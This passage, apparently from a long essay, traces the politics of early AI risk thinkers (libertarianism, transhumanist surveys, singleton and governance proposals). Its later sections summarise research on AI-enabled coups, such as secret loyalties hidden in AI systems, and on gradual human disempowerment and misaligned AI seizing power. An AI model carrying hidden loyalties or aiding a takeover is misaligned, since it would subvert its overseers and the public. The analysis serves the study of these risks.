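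The successes with fishing and CFCs are encouraging, but limits on AI would be a much harder test. It is easy to see whether a neighbour is fishing in your spot, and industry could replace CFCs fairly cheaply. If the United States and China restricted AI training, admitted each other's inspectors and kept to the agreement for decades, even though either could have gained a great deal by cheating, people who think only a singleton can restrain competition should change their minds. If such agreements fail whenever a country could gain by cheating, defenders of a multipolar world will have to hope that defence becomes much easier than attack, or accept whatever competition leads to.

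## Was the early field libertarian?

The early AI risk thinkers made such different proposals in large part because they held different beliefs about takeoff, tyranny and coordination. The common account instead explains their work by their politics. If it means that everyone involved wanted less government, it is easy to refute. A more careful version is that libertarians were unusually numerous, that they funded much of the work, and that their distrust of governments narrowed what everyone else considered possible.

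### The libertarian starting point

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom all posted on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) reports a poll of the list from February and March 2002, in which 56 per cent of respondents called themselves "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance". Another 15 per cent preferred some alternative system, generally one with a minimal state. By comparison, no Libertarian Party candidate for US president has ever won much more than 3 per cent of the vote.

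The poll is imperfect because some of the anarchists may have been left-wing and only people who cared enough to answer took part. But its results match what Hughes saw in the list's daily traffic and what Goertzel had written two years earlier. Max More had softened his principles by then, but the reading list he attached to them still included Friedrich Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a well-known case for anarcho-capitalism. In 2001, the Extropians announced a political action committee to defend technology against people who wanted to restrict it, from Greenpeace to Bill Joy.

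Anders Sandberg, who founded a Swedish transhumanist group, noticed in 1994 that transhumanism could be combined with many kinds of politics. He thought libertarian transhumanism had spread furthest on the internet because its supporters were the best organised. As a result, newcomers met libertarian transhumanists before those with other politics.

Hughes also suggested that libertarians would find the Singularity especially attractive because nobody has to vote for it, pay taxes for it or organise anything. An individual who keeps up with the technology can also hope to come through it well, even if most people do not. He later extended the argument to those who feared the Singularity, such as Yudkowsky's institute, which relied on a small group of programmers rather than governments.

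This is a better argument than citing the Extropians' magazine. If it is right, a libertarian might still propose something very unlibertarian, such as a machine that governs the Solar System, because he never seriously considered asking a legislature for help.

### Thiel's money

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the Singularity Institute's principal backer, according to Hughes. He also gave money to a project for floating cities beyond the reach of any state, and to a group supporting Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican, for president in 2012. The New Atlantis reported that Thiel sat on a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Singularity Summit, moderated by Michael Vassar of the institute. Thiel told the audience that he had known from a young age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he heard about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

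A donor can influence a field without changing anyone's opinions, by deciding who can afford to work on a problem full time. Yudkowsky had an institute and a wealthy patron, while Hibbard, who wanted a regulatory agency, wrote about AI alongside a university job. If donors consistently prefer people who ask nothing of governments, a field can fill up with such people even though they are all sincere.

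But Thiel's choice was odd for a libertarian. He wanted people to be able to leave their governments, yet he supported researchers who hoped to build a machine whose control nobody could escape. Perhaps he did not take that part of the plan seriously, or perhaps he liked that it needed no legislation. Some of the institute's supporters saw libertarianism as an obstacle. One of them, arguing with Hanson online, said that an attraction to libertarianism was by far the main reason people who broadly shared Hanson's view of the future rejected the institute's conclusions. According to this supporter, a single system of control sounded too evil to them, however good the arguments for it were.

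In lectures in 2025, Thiel attacked people who warn about AI risk, arguing that their warnings could lead to a world government. Caplan had made a calmer version of the same argument in 2008. The lectures do not show what Thiel believed when he was funding the field, but they make it hard to argue that his money bought its agreement, since the best-known person he had funded was by then asking for a worldwide ban.

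### The contest for the association's board

Hughes thought that libertarians had also captured the wider movement. In his account, they and the self-described Singularitarians, who believed a Singularity was coming, campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association, which had recently renamed itself Humanity+. They pushed out the left and brought in allies such as Patri Friedman, the leader of the floating-cities project and a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman. They then came to dominate the transhumanist community with the support of Thiel's philanthropy.

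Hughes had been the association's executive director and was on the losing side of the dispute, so his account needs to be compared with other records, in which the dispute appears less dramatic.

Shortly before the Humanity+ board election in January 2009, a blogger who campaigned for longer lives complained that the association had become unthreatening and middle-of-the-road, with too much attention to "policy, government, control". In Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009), the blogger preferred "freedom" and getting things done directly, but accepted that the new strategy appealed to many people.

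The Mormon Transhumanist Association, an affiliate whose voting members could take part in the election, published the result in *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009). Friedman won a one-year seat. The other seven winners included George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Mike LaTorra and Mike Treder. A year later the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Hughes had founded with Bostrom, counted all four among its own people. So Hughes's associates won half of the eight seats in the election that supposedly removed them. Hughes was still secretary of Humanity+ in August, according to a press release that Clement (2009) forwarded to the Extropians' list in *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+*.

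The real departure came in January 2010, when IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were "stepping down" after eight years. One reader commented that it looked like a formal "divorce" between the two organisations. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) lists Vassar and Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute, among the candidates in that month's election.

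A libertarian faction in control would be unlikely to have chosen Goertzel as the new chair. He had rejected the Extropians' case for abolishing government, and the year after his appointment he proposed an AI Nanny to police the planet. Hughes may still be right about the pressure, since organisations write "stepping down" whether people leave happily or not. He may also be right that the balance shifted towards the Singularity Institute.

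Hughes's story is also hard to use as evidence about the early field. If libertarians had to take over the association in 2009, they did not control it before. By then, Bostrom had published his papers on existential risk and singletons, and Yudkowsky had designed the Sysop and Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

### What transhumanists said about their politics

In two surveys, the association asked its members, "How would you describe your politics?" Hughes (2006) posted the answers in *Politics of the WTA*. Members chose from more than twenty labels, which the table combines into larger groups.

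| Political label | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Left: socialists, left anarchists, greens, social democrats, progressives, US-style liberals and similar | 35% | 38% |
| Libertarian: libertarians, European liberals, anarcho-capitalists, followers of Ayn Rand, minarchists | 23% | 22% |
| Conservative | 4% | 2% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Supporter of some future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
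| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Anarcho-capitalists, who had set the tone of the Extropians' magazine, made up 4 per cent of respondents in 2003 and 2 per cent in 2005.

Hughes later wrote that left-wing transhumanists outnumbered conservatives and libertarians two to one in the surveys of 2003, 2005 and 2007. His published figures for the first two years do not quite support this. They were 35 per cent against 27 in 2003 and 38 against 24 in 2005, or about 1.3 to 1 and 1.6 to 1. These ratios count "European liberals", who were 6 and then 7 per cent of respondents, as libertarians. A liberal in continental Europe typically favours free markets but does not want to abolish the state. If they are left out of the libertarian total, the ratios rise to about 1.7 and 2.2 to 1.

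Hughes used the figures differently at different times. In 2006 people were accusing the association of being socialist. Hughes, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980, replied that only 14 to 17 per cent of members were socialists, fewer than the libertarians, and that the left as a whole made up less than 40 per cent. After the dispute over the board, he wrote that libertarians had captured a movement whose majority leaned left. In both surveys, the left was the largest group but not a majority.

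*H+ and Religion* (Hughes 2007) reports that more than 1,100 members answered the two early surveys, the first in 2004, and that about 45 per cent of them lived in the United States. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds 2008), written from outside the movement, reports that 90 per cent of respondents to the third survey were male. In that survey, 16 per cent chose the label "technoprogressive", which Hughes's own side had popularised. Members chose whether to reply, and those with strong political views may have been keener to do so.

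The more serious limitation is that the respondents were transhumanists, most of whom did not work on AI risk. Many had joined because they wanted to live longer or improve their minds. Reynolds noted that just under a third of respondents to the third survey expected new technologies to cause an abrupt, cataclysmic change across the world by 2040. If 30 of the 1,100 people in the early surveys were seriously working on the dangers of AI, they would be less than 3 per cent of the sample, and all of them could have been anarcho-capitalists without changing the overall results much.

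Libertarians made up 56 per cent of the Extropians' list and 22 per cent of the association, although the two had many members in common. Whether "the early field" was libertarian therefore depends on which group it resembled. Yudkowsky and Hanson came out of the Extropians' list, while Bostrom posted to the list and founded the association.

Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reported on a later survey of 818 people who answered an online questionnaire over nine days in July. Of these, 41.8 per cent expected a single world government within a hundred years, and 20.1 per cent expected the abolition of government. These forecasts are limited evidence of political views, since a libertarian might expect a world government and dread it. Still, far fewer respondents predicted the stateless future that More had promised his readers.

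The other survey bears on Hughes's idea that the Singularity appeals to libertarians because it needs no collective action. The IEET reported that more than 400 readers answered its 2013 survey about their beliefs, and 48 per cent of them called themselves technoprogressive. Hughes (2013) reported in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* that 58 per cent of the radical leftists in the survey supported singularitarianism, against 45 per cent of everybody else. He suggested that revolutionaries have always liked the idea of a sudden break that brings a new social order. That is plausible, and it weakens the claim that the belief is distinctively libertarian. But on a left-wing institute's website, "everybody else" would have included a great many moderate leftists, so the comparison is weak evidence about libertarians.

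### Carrico's objection

Dale Carrico, a persistent critic of transhumanism, thought the movement was far less left-wing than Hughes made it sound. On his blog, Amor Mundi, he wrote that only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists supported a basic income. He thought a larger number would attack it as socialism, because so many of them were market libertarians and neoliberals. He did not object to Hughes's own politics, and the two had sat together on a panel about basic income in 2005.

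Carrico relied on his impressions of what transhumanists wrote, not on a count. In Amor Mundi's *superlative summary* (2007), a correspondent who was not a libertarian agreed that libertarian ideologues were prevalent in transhumanist circles.

He and Hughes could both be partly right. More than a third of members might put themselves on the left without caring much about basic income. A survey also counts each member once, while someone who reads a mailing list or a blog's comments mainly notices those who write most. If the libertarians wrote more, they would have seemed more numerous to Carrico and had more influence over newcomers.

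Carrico also made an argument that no survey of opinions could answer. He denied that anyone can be in favour of "technology" in general, because people have to decide which technologies to develop, who will pay for them and who will use them, and those are political decisions. A movement that welcomes socialists and anarcho-capitalists alike, and asks them to agree only on technology, has to ignore these decisions. He thought this mostly helped the right, whatever the members believed. On this view, Hughes meant well but made matters worse by giving the movement a progressive reputation.

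### Other things critics may mean

Émile Torres, who once belonged to the TESCREAL movement, makes a similar argument about effects. In Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man*, written during the 2024 American election campaign, Torres writes that the movement "supersedes the political spectrum". Torres expected a victory for Donald Trump and JD Vance to mean fewer rules for technology companies, leaving billionaires more money to build human-level AI. Torres also argues that people who fear AI make the race worse, because each company thinks it must finish ahead of others that are less careful.

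The same article attacks Bostrom for taking worldwide surveillance seriously. That may be a good objection, but worldwide surveillance is not a libertarian idea. Torres is better understood as saying that the movement served the interests of very rich men, some of whom are libertarians. The proposals its members made are not strong evidence either way.

Bell and Taillandier offer the most useful alternative to the libertarian label by distinguishing two main strands in transhumanism since the Cold War. The Extropians rejected the authority of states altogether. The other strand, which they associate with Bostrom, favoured governing technology globally through a mixture of state and market regulation. Bostrom thought governments should subsidise beneficial human enhancements and outlaw harmful ones. He also saw that markets would do little to prevent human extinction, because firms can hardly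 earn money now by protecting people in the distant future.

Bell and Taillandier nevertheless call both strands liberal, because people in both put individual liberty first and accepted a capitalist economy. Transhumanists had not always been liberal in this sense. In the 1920s the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal hoped to transform the human body and thought abolishing capitalism was a necessary step towards it. Bostrom instead wanted to strengthen existing institutions and share the benefits of superintelligence afterwards.

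Members of the early field argued about whether to have a world government but seldom about whether private companies should own the machines. Some people who call the field libertarian may be reacting to this. The observation is fair, but "libertarian" is the wrong word for it, because most governments and large political parties also take private ownership for granted.

### A libertarian who wants a ban

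Yudkowsky is a good test case because he has described his politics in public for more than 25 years. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he still counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians". Robert Heinlein was an American science fiction writer whom many libertarians admire, and a liberaltarian is a mix of liberal and libertarian. The essay opens with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, which Yudkowsky read as a child and never forgot, that all tax revenue ultimately depends on a gun pointed at someone's head. Yudkowsky goes on to call for an international ban on more powerful AI, backed by military force.

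These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Most libertarians accept that force is legitimate to stop one person from killing another. Yudkowsky believes whoever builds a superintelligence with present methods will kill everyone, including people on the other side of the world who never agreed to the risk. A libertarian who agreed could support the ban on ordinary libertarian grounds. An anarcho-capitalist would still object to states enforcing it, and Yudkowsky expects some of his fellow liberaltarians to roll their eyes at his distinction between lawful and unlawful violence.

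Yudkowsky's background affects how he argues. He insists on calling the treaty a use of force, while diplomats tend to speak of commitments and compliance, and he thinks that someone who grew up on Heinlein and Orwell should be ashamed to deny it. The bluntness that got him accused of wanting to bomb data centres comes partly from a libertarian habit of seeing every law as a threat of force.

One remark in the essay supports the careful version of the libertarian reading. After an American proposal on data centres gained an export rule that he may have inspired, he wrote that politicians were sometimes much more sensible "than angry libertarian literature had led me to believe" decades earlier. He does not connect this remark with his opposition in 2001 to giving Congress authority over AI research. But if libertarian books had given him too low an opinion of politicians, they probably made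 it easier for him to leave governments out of his first plan.

That influence had limits. Yudkowsky's description of his politics has changed much less than his recommendations. He first proposed a private team, then a treaty between the great powers once he lost confidence that such a team could succeed. Someone who knew only that he was a kind of libertarian could not have predicted either proposal.

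### What the proposals reveal about their authors

Not everyone in the early field was libertarian. Hughes and Hibbard wanted regulation, Joy wanted a ban, and Bostrom argued for stronger global governance. But these examples are only weak evidence against the claim that libertarians were heavily overrepresented.

If 56 per cent of people in the field were libertarians, as on the Extropians' list in 2002, the chance that at least two of five people picked at random would not be libertarians is 1 − 0.56^5 − 5 × 0.44 × 0.56^4, or about 73 per cent. If 22 per cent were libertarians, as in the association's 2005 survey, the chance would be about 99 per cent. Finding at least two exceptions among five well-known writers is therefore likely in either case, and does not tell us much about which figure is more accurate. Even if 80 per cent were libertarians, it would happen about a quarter of the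 time.

The famous writers are not a random sample, either. People remember authors with striking proposals, and anyone comparing positions will look for authors who disagree. Such a comparison gives Hibbard as much space as a hundred people who posted to the Extropians' mailing list and never wrote a paper. A better test would start from a complete list, such as everyone who worked for the Singularity Institute or spoke at its events before 2010, and look up what each person said about politics. Much of the material is still in public archives.

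A proposal is also an unreliable guide to its author's values, because it depends on what the author believes about the technology. Hanson, who trusted markets, told Yudkowsky that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if AI could improve as suddenly as Yudkowsky thought. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had opposite views of government in 2003, but both later recommended controlling AI through its chips. Yudkowsky could therefore have supported a singleton while still being a libertarian, and Hanson may have preferred property law for reasons other than ideology.

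The best-known writers did not divide along political lines over whether to expect a local takeoff. Yudkowsky expected one, but Hanson and Caplan, who are at least as libertarian, did not, and neither did Hughes and Hibbard on the left. This counts against one defense of the libertarian reading, which is that politics influences beliefs about technology, so someone who distrusts governments might be quick to accept that AI will arrive too suddenly for them to respond. If many people reasoned this way, most libertarians would have expected a local takeoff and most of their opponents would have doubted it.

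The pattern is clearer in their beliefs about governments. Yudkowsky in 2001, Hanson and Caplan all thought governments would probably handle new problems badly. Hughes and Hibbard had more faith in elected governments, at least when a mass movement was pushing them, and they did the most detailed early work on how to regulate AI. Five people are too few to prove anything, and these beliefs could have come from experience as easily as from ideology. But Hughes and Hibbard had to work out who would inspect laboratories, license powerful computers and pay for safety research, and writers who expected little from governments had less reason to consider those questions.

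## What the proposals overlooked about power

Writers in all four positions, including those with high hopes for governments, left out important questions about power. Several described the danger of concentrated power clearly but then moved on to other topics.

### Early warnings

In his 2005 paper on singletons, based on remarks he had published in 2002, Bostrom warned that a state, elite or individual with a decisive lead might harm or dispossess everyone else. This could happen even if machines obeyed their owners. Bostrom also wrote that a singleton's inhabitants, or their elected representatives, could decide its goals, but he did not explain how people outside the leading project would get a say.

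In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a *common good principle*, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could honour it by promising to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year with everyone alive. The principle would start as a voluntary commitment and might later become law. Such a promise is easy to make because it costs nothing today. By the time the company owed any money, it might be richer than most of the governments whose courts would have to enforce the promise.

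Bell and Taillandier report that in the same book, Bostrom imagined that the designers of a singleton could make it serve "all the parties that have a say in its construction". Most people alive would probably have no say in how it was built.

Others had seen the problem too. In 2000, Joy quoted a warning about a tiny elite, and in 2003, Hibbard told the Singularity Institute that the owners of the biggest computers would decide what AIs valued.

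### "Acton is for humans"

On 30 November 2008, a programmer called Chris Hibbert (not Bill Hibbard, who wanted regulation) commented on Yudkowsky's post in favour of singletons. He wrote that fear of government was "perhaps my only phobia", and that a government with absolute power terrified him absolutely. He cited Lord Acton, the Victorian historian who wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely.

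Hibbert objected to a singleton however people arranged it. He thought a single ruler would become corrupt, and the members of a ruling group would fight one another for control. He did not think voting would solve the problem, because democracies can make terrible mistakes in a hurry. Somebody would also have to write the first constitution, and he asked why anyone should trust that person to be as good as George Washington and turn down the chance to be king. He preferred a world of contending powers, even with "lots of incidental casualties", because there would at least be periods when nobody was fully in charge. He expected a tyrant to eventually capture a singleton, leaving little hope that freedom would return.

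One writer replied, "Acton is for humans." The writer argued that keeping human corruption out of a well-designed AI was as easy as not growing pizza on a palm tree, but conceded that working out how to create such an AI and trusting the humans who set it up were "not simple."

Hibbert's objection also appears in LessWrong's *All of Chris_Hibbert's Comments + Replies*. The reply to it is almost certainly Yudkowsky's, because the next commenter told the reply's writer that "Chris is righter than you" and criticised "your 80% majority", a voting rule Yudkowsky had suggested in the post.

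Yudkowsky's answer is reasonable, since a designed mind need not share our evolved appetite for power. But Hibbert had also asked about the founders, and on that point Yudkowsky agreed with him and offered no solution. Carl Shulman then argued that people who are unsure about morality should favour a singleton, because it can dissolve itself later, whereas nobody can call back a wave of colonists. That is a good argument if whoever controls the singleton is willing to dissolve it, but few rulers have given up power as Washington did.

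Within a few comments, readers were discussing whether a hundred neighbours with giant lasers could stop a torturer in a distant solar system, and none of them returned to the question of who would write the constitution.

### The gaps in each position

The table shows how the four positions answered five questions about power, or came closest to answering them.

| | One superintelligence (Yudkowsky) | Global governance (Bostrom) | Markets and law (Hanson, More) | Democratic control (Hughes, Hibbard, Joy) |
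|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the builders? | The builders themselves | Whoever leads, perhaps under treaty | Investors and customers | Public agencies that grant licences |
| Who watches the people in charge? | A Last Judge, once, before launch | Other monitors | Competitors | Voters, unions and journalists |
| How do people without capital live? | On an equal share of the Solar System | On a share of the benefits, afterwards | On a tax on ems, as a second best | On a basic income |
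| How does the public consent? | The AI estimates what people would want | Governments agree for them | By trading, or by leaving | Through elections and a mass movement |
| What restrains large firms meanwhile? | Almost nothing | Mainly a voluntary principle | Other firms | Inspections, once a movement has won them |

Yudkowsky's position is weakest on who should build AI. In 2013 he met staff of a charitable foundation that was considering how his institute should work. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation was not making AI friendly on its own and that he did not expect this to change, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it". He had earlier said, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take over "responsibility for seeing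 the planet through to safety".

The critic who quoted this remark worried that it made the whole subject look ridiculous. The remark also shows that colleagues at one small charity expected to decide among themselves who would take over a responsibility for everyone. Few other people wanted that responsibility, and people don't need permission to do mathematics. The arrangement would have become a serious problem only if the group had come close to succeeding.

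After Yudkowsky's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, The New Atlantis (2009) objected that scientists and technocrats cannot settle questions of values for everyone else. Coherent Extrapolated Volition was partly meant to meet this objection by having the machine consult humanity's values instead of the programmers'. But outsiders would have to trust the programmers to install that design rather than a similar one that consulted only the programmers and their friends. The two programs might behave identically until it was too late. The Last Judge would not help much if the programmers also chose the judge.

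Russell, one of the readers discussing lasers, suggested a more ordinary safeguard. He thought a healthy society could produce checkable accounts of roughly how people were using its resources. A torturer would also need subcontractors, who would leave traces. Strangely, people in these debates rarely proposed this kind of auditing for an AI laboratory. Bostrom did propose monitors for the officers who would watch his freedom tags, but someone would still control the monitors, and Caplan had explained how a bad world government might become permanent.

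Some writers did consider people without capital, but decided that they had no claim. Bell and Taillandier report that in 1991 More thought economic success reflected moral superiority and that concern for equality did not justify interfering with individual rights. That is a moral position, and "oversight" is too mild a word for it. Hanson worried about people who owned nothing, but he doubted that governments would manage to compensate them.

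Hanson saw that outsiders judge a project by what it could do to them, however kind its plans are. Yudkowsky missed this. Hanson told him that a person who steps on an ant would not call it total war, but an ant that understood what was happening might. An estimate of what outsiders would want is no substitute for asking for their consent. Hughes and Hibbard did want to ask, but they never explained how to build a mass movement against a danger that had not yet hurt anybody.

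Few early writers besides Hibbard said much about what large firms would do in the meantime. Even in 2020, when companies were already leading the research, Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn mainly recommended continuity. As Bell and Taillandier describe their argument, drastic technological change would probably favour economic elites and powerful states, so people who dislike such shifts should want the existing distribution of wealth and power to stay fairly stable. Governments could share the benefits of superintelligence after a safe transition. But whoever controlled the technology by then would need other people's cooperation less, and so would have less reason to share.

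### The faith in experts

Bell and Taillandier think these writers shared *vanguardism*, a habit much older than AI. People usually associate the word with Lenin's idea that a small, disciplined party should lead the working class. According to Bell and Taillandier, both socialist and liberal transhumanists gave scientific or economic elites a vital part in deciding what humanity should do next.

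Bell and Taillandier trace this back to the 1920s, when Haldane wrote that only the biologist could remake life. In the 1970s the futurist F. M. Esfandiary predicted that computer networks would let everyone vote on everything and make political institutions unnecessary. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wanted to ensure that "the right experts are selected, listened to, and understood". Bell and Taillandier find an underlying belief that people will flourish mainly through changes to human nature, and much less through better institutions. They conclude that most of these thinkers ultimately hoped for a world without politics as we know it. Thinkers who expected political conflict to disappear had little reason to work out who would win it.

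Goertzel made a similar complaint about "AI vanguardism" in a 2015 review of *Superintelligence*, where he objected to leaving advanced AI to a small elite. He had proposed the AI Nanny himself four years earlier, which weakens his complaint, though he had suggested that an open, democratic project should build it.

Bell and Taillandier's diagnosis of vanguardism is persuasive for Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but they stretch it too far by applying it to the Extropians. Max More, an Extropian, expected planners to decide badly because no group of experts could know enough. If vanguardism includes both trusting experts and refusing to trust them, it is hard to think of a political programme it would exclude. Many of these writers do seem, more narrowly, to have trusted whoever would operate the system they had designed and to have given little thought to how someone might capture it.

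### Coups with obedient machines

Two works from 2025 deal with much of what was missing. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could seize a country using AI that does exactly as they ask. Their summary, also called *AI-enabled coups*, points out that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and those people can refuse, leak the plan or change sides.

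AI systems that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could remove this protection. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists three ways:

- Leaders could replace their staff with AI workers loyal only to them.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. If an army then bought those systems, the plotter would control part of the army.
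- A few people could keep the most powerful abilities to themselves, either because their project is far ahead of its rivals or because they shut out their own colleagues.

The people most likely to plot to seize power are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they might succeed even in an established democracy.

A coup that needs fewer people is less likely to be exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup requires 100 people and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If machines can do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. The machines would not decide independently. A thousand copies of one AI model would probably all obey or all refuse, so the outcome would depend heavily on how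 its developers trained it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures are less dramatic than the Sysop or the freedom tag, but they address the problem Yudkowsky had called "not simple". They also draw on positions that once seemed opposed. Hibbard would have welcomed the audits, and buying from rival suppliers uses competition, as More wanted, to keep a government from depending on one company.

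In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that a human coup would also make it much easier for misaligned machines to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. This partly supports Yudkowsky's old claim that people who fight over an AI's values are fighting over who gets to commit suicide. But he treated that claim as a reason not to worry about such fights, when it is a reason to prevent them.

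### Losing power without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if nobody tries to take it from them. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to act on what people want. This could happen through a long series of decisions that each make sense to whoever makes them, without a sudden jump in AI ability or a hostile AI.

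For example, if wages make up 60 per cent of a country's income and the government taxes all income at the same rate, it gets 60 per cent of its revenue from workers and has a strong reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If wages fall to 5 per cent of income, nearly all its revenue comes from the owners of machines. The owners then have more money for lobbying, and the government has more reason to listen to them, so workers' loss of economic influence also reduces their political influence.

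*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to disaster, in which firms adopt AI so widely that displaced workers can no longer afford basic necessities. Many separate actors contribute, so a regulator has no single culprit or event to stop. Much of the protection would have to come later, through managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Hughes's basic income suits this danger better than it suits any that the Singularity Institute discussed.

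*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. The assumption may be wrong, because people who lose their jobs stop buying things and can still vote, strike or riot, any of which might reduce the investment that progress depends on. Progress might continue anyway if automated firms sold mainly to one another, as in Scott Alexander's 2016 scenario.

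Alexander's essay and Hanson's work on ems already described most of the economic mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues extend it to culture and the state and treat it as a problem to solve. They call for more data, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society.

### Three explanations

If libertarian politics caused the gaps in these proposals, the writers should have been alarmed about states and calm about firms. Max More fits this almost perfectly, since he feared "coercive power" and regarded Microsoft's dominance as success. Hibbert fits too. He thought highly of most of the Extropians he knew, and when Yudkowsky asked his readers what they would do with $10 trillion, Hibbert wanted to spend some of it on unwinding the welfare state. Yet his fear of government led him to ask who would write the constitution, so in this case libertarianism exposed a gap.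 Libertarianism also can't explain why Bostrom, who wanted much stronger global governance, said so little about firms, or why Yudkowsky, who was a libertarian, wanted to create the most powerful authority in history.

Shared technocratic habits left gaps in nearly every camp's thinking about power. Yudkowsky trusted the brightest researchers, and Bostrom's later work relied on choosing the right experts. Joy wanted scientists to swear an ethical oath. Even Hibbard, who distrusted the institute's elitism, wanted experts in human behaviour to teach a machine to recognise happiness. The market camp is the exception, because its neglect of people without capital has more to do with its views on property and government. Hughes and Hibbard fit only partly, since they also called for a mass movement to keep the experts honest, which technocrats do not usually do.

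If belief in a local takeoff explains why the proposals overlooked power, we would expect the writers who held that belief to worry only about misalignment. This describes Yudkowsky well, because if a machine will escape everybody's control within a week, it hardly matters who owns it. The writers who doubted a sudden takeoff also had more to say about other kinds of power: Hanson wrote about property, Caplan about tyranny, and Hughes and Hibbard about regulators.

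A local takeoff does not by itself make human power less important. If the machine obeys its builders, it makes them all-powerful, which is why Bostrom listed a decisive lead among his dangers. Yudkowsky could set this danger aside only because he also believed that anyone skilled enough to control a superintelligence would be wise enough to use it for everyone, a belief about experts that does not depend on how fast machines improve.

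Technocratic habits therefore fit the record best, except among the Extropians. The expectation of a sudden takeoff made those habits more harmful, because such a takeoff would leave no time to correct a bad choice about who should build the AI. That expectation was also less well supported than it seemed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that nobody should have been very confident of a fast takeoff in the early or mid-2000s, because its supporters had not yet addressed many of the possible counterarguments. Some people changed their minds when others later published the case for a slower takeoff.

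Another, more forgiving explanation is that the companies now leading AI research did not exist or had not yet taken it up, so there was little to watch. This excuses much of the silence before 2010. But in 2003, when by his own account no machine approached real intelligence, Hibbard saw the problem just by asking who would be able to afford the computers.
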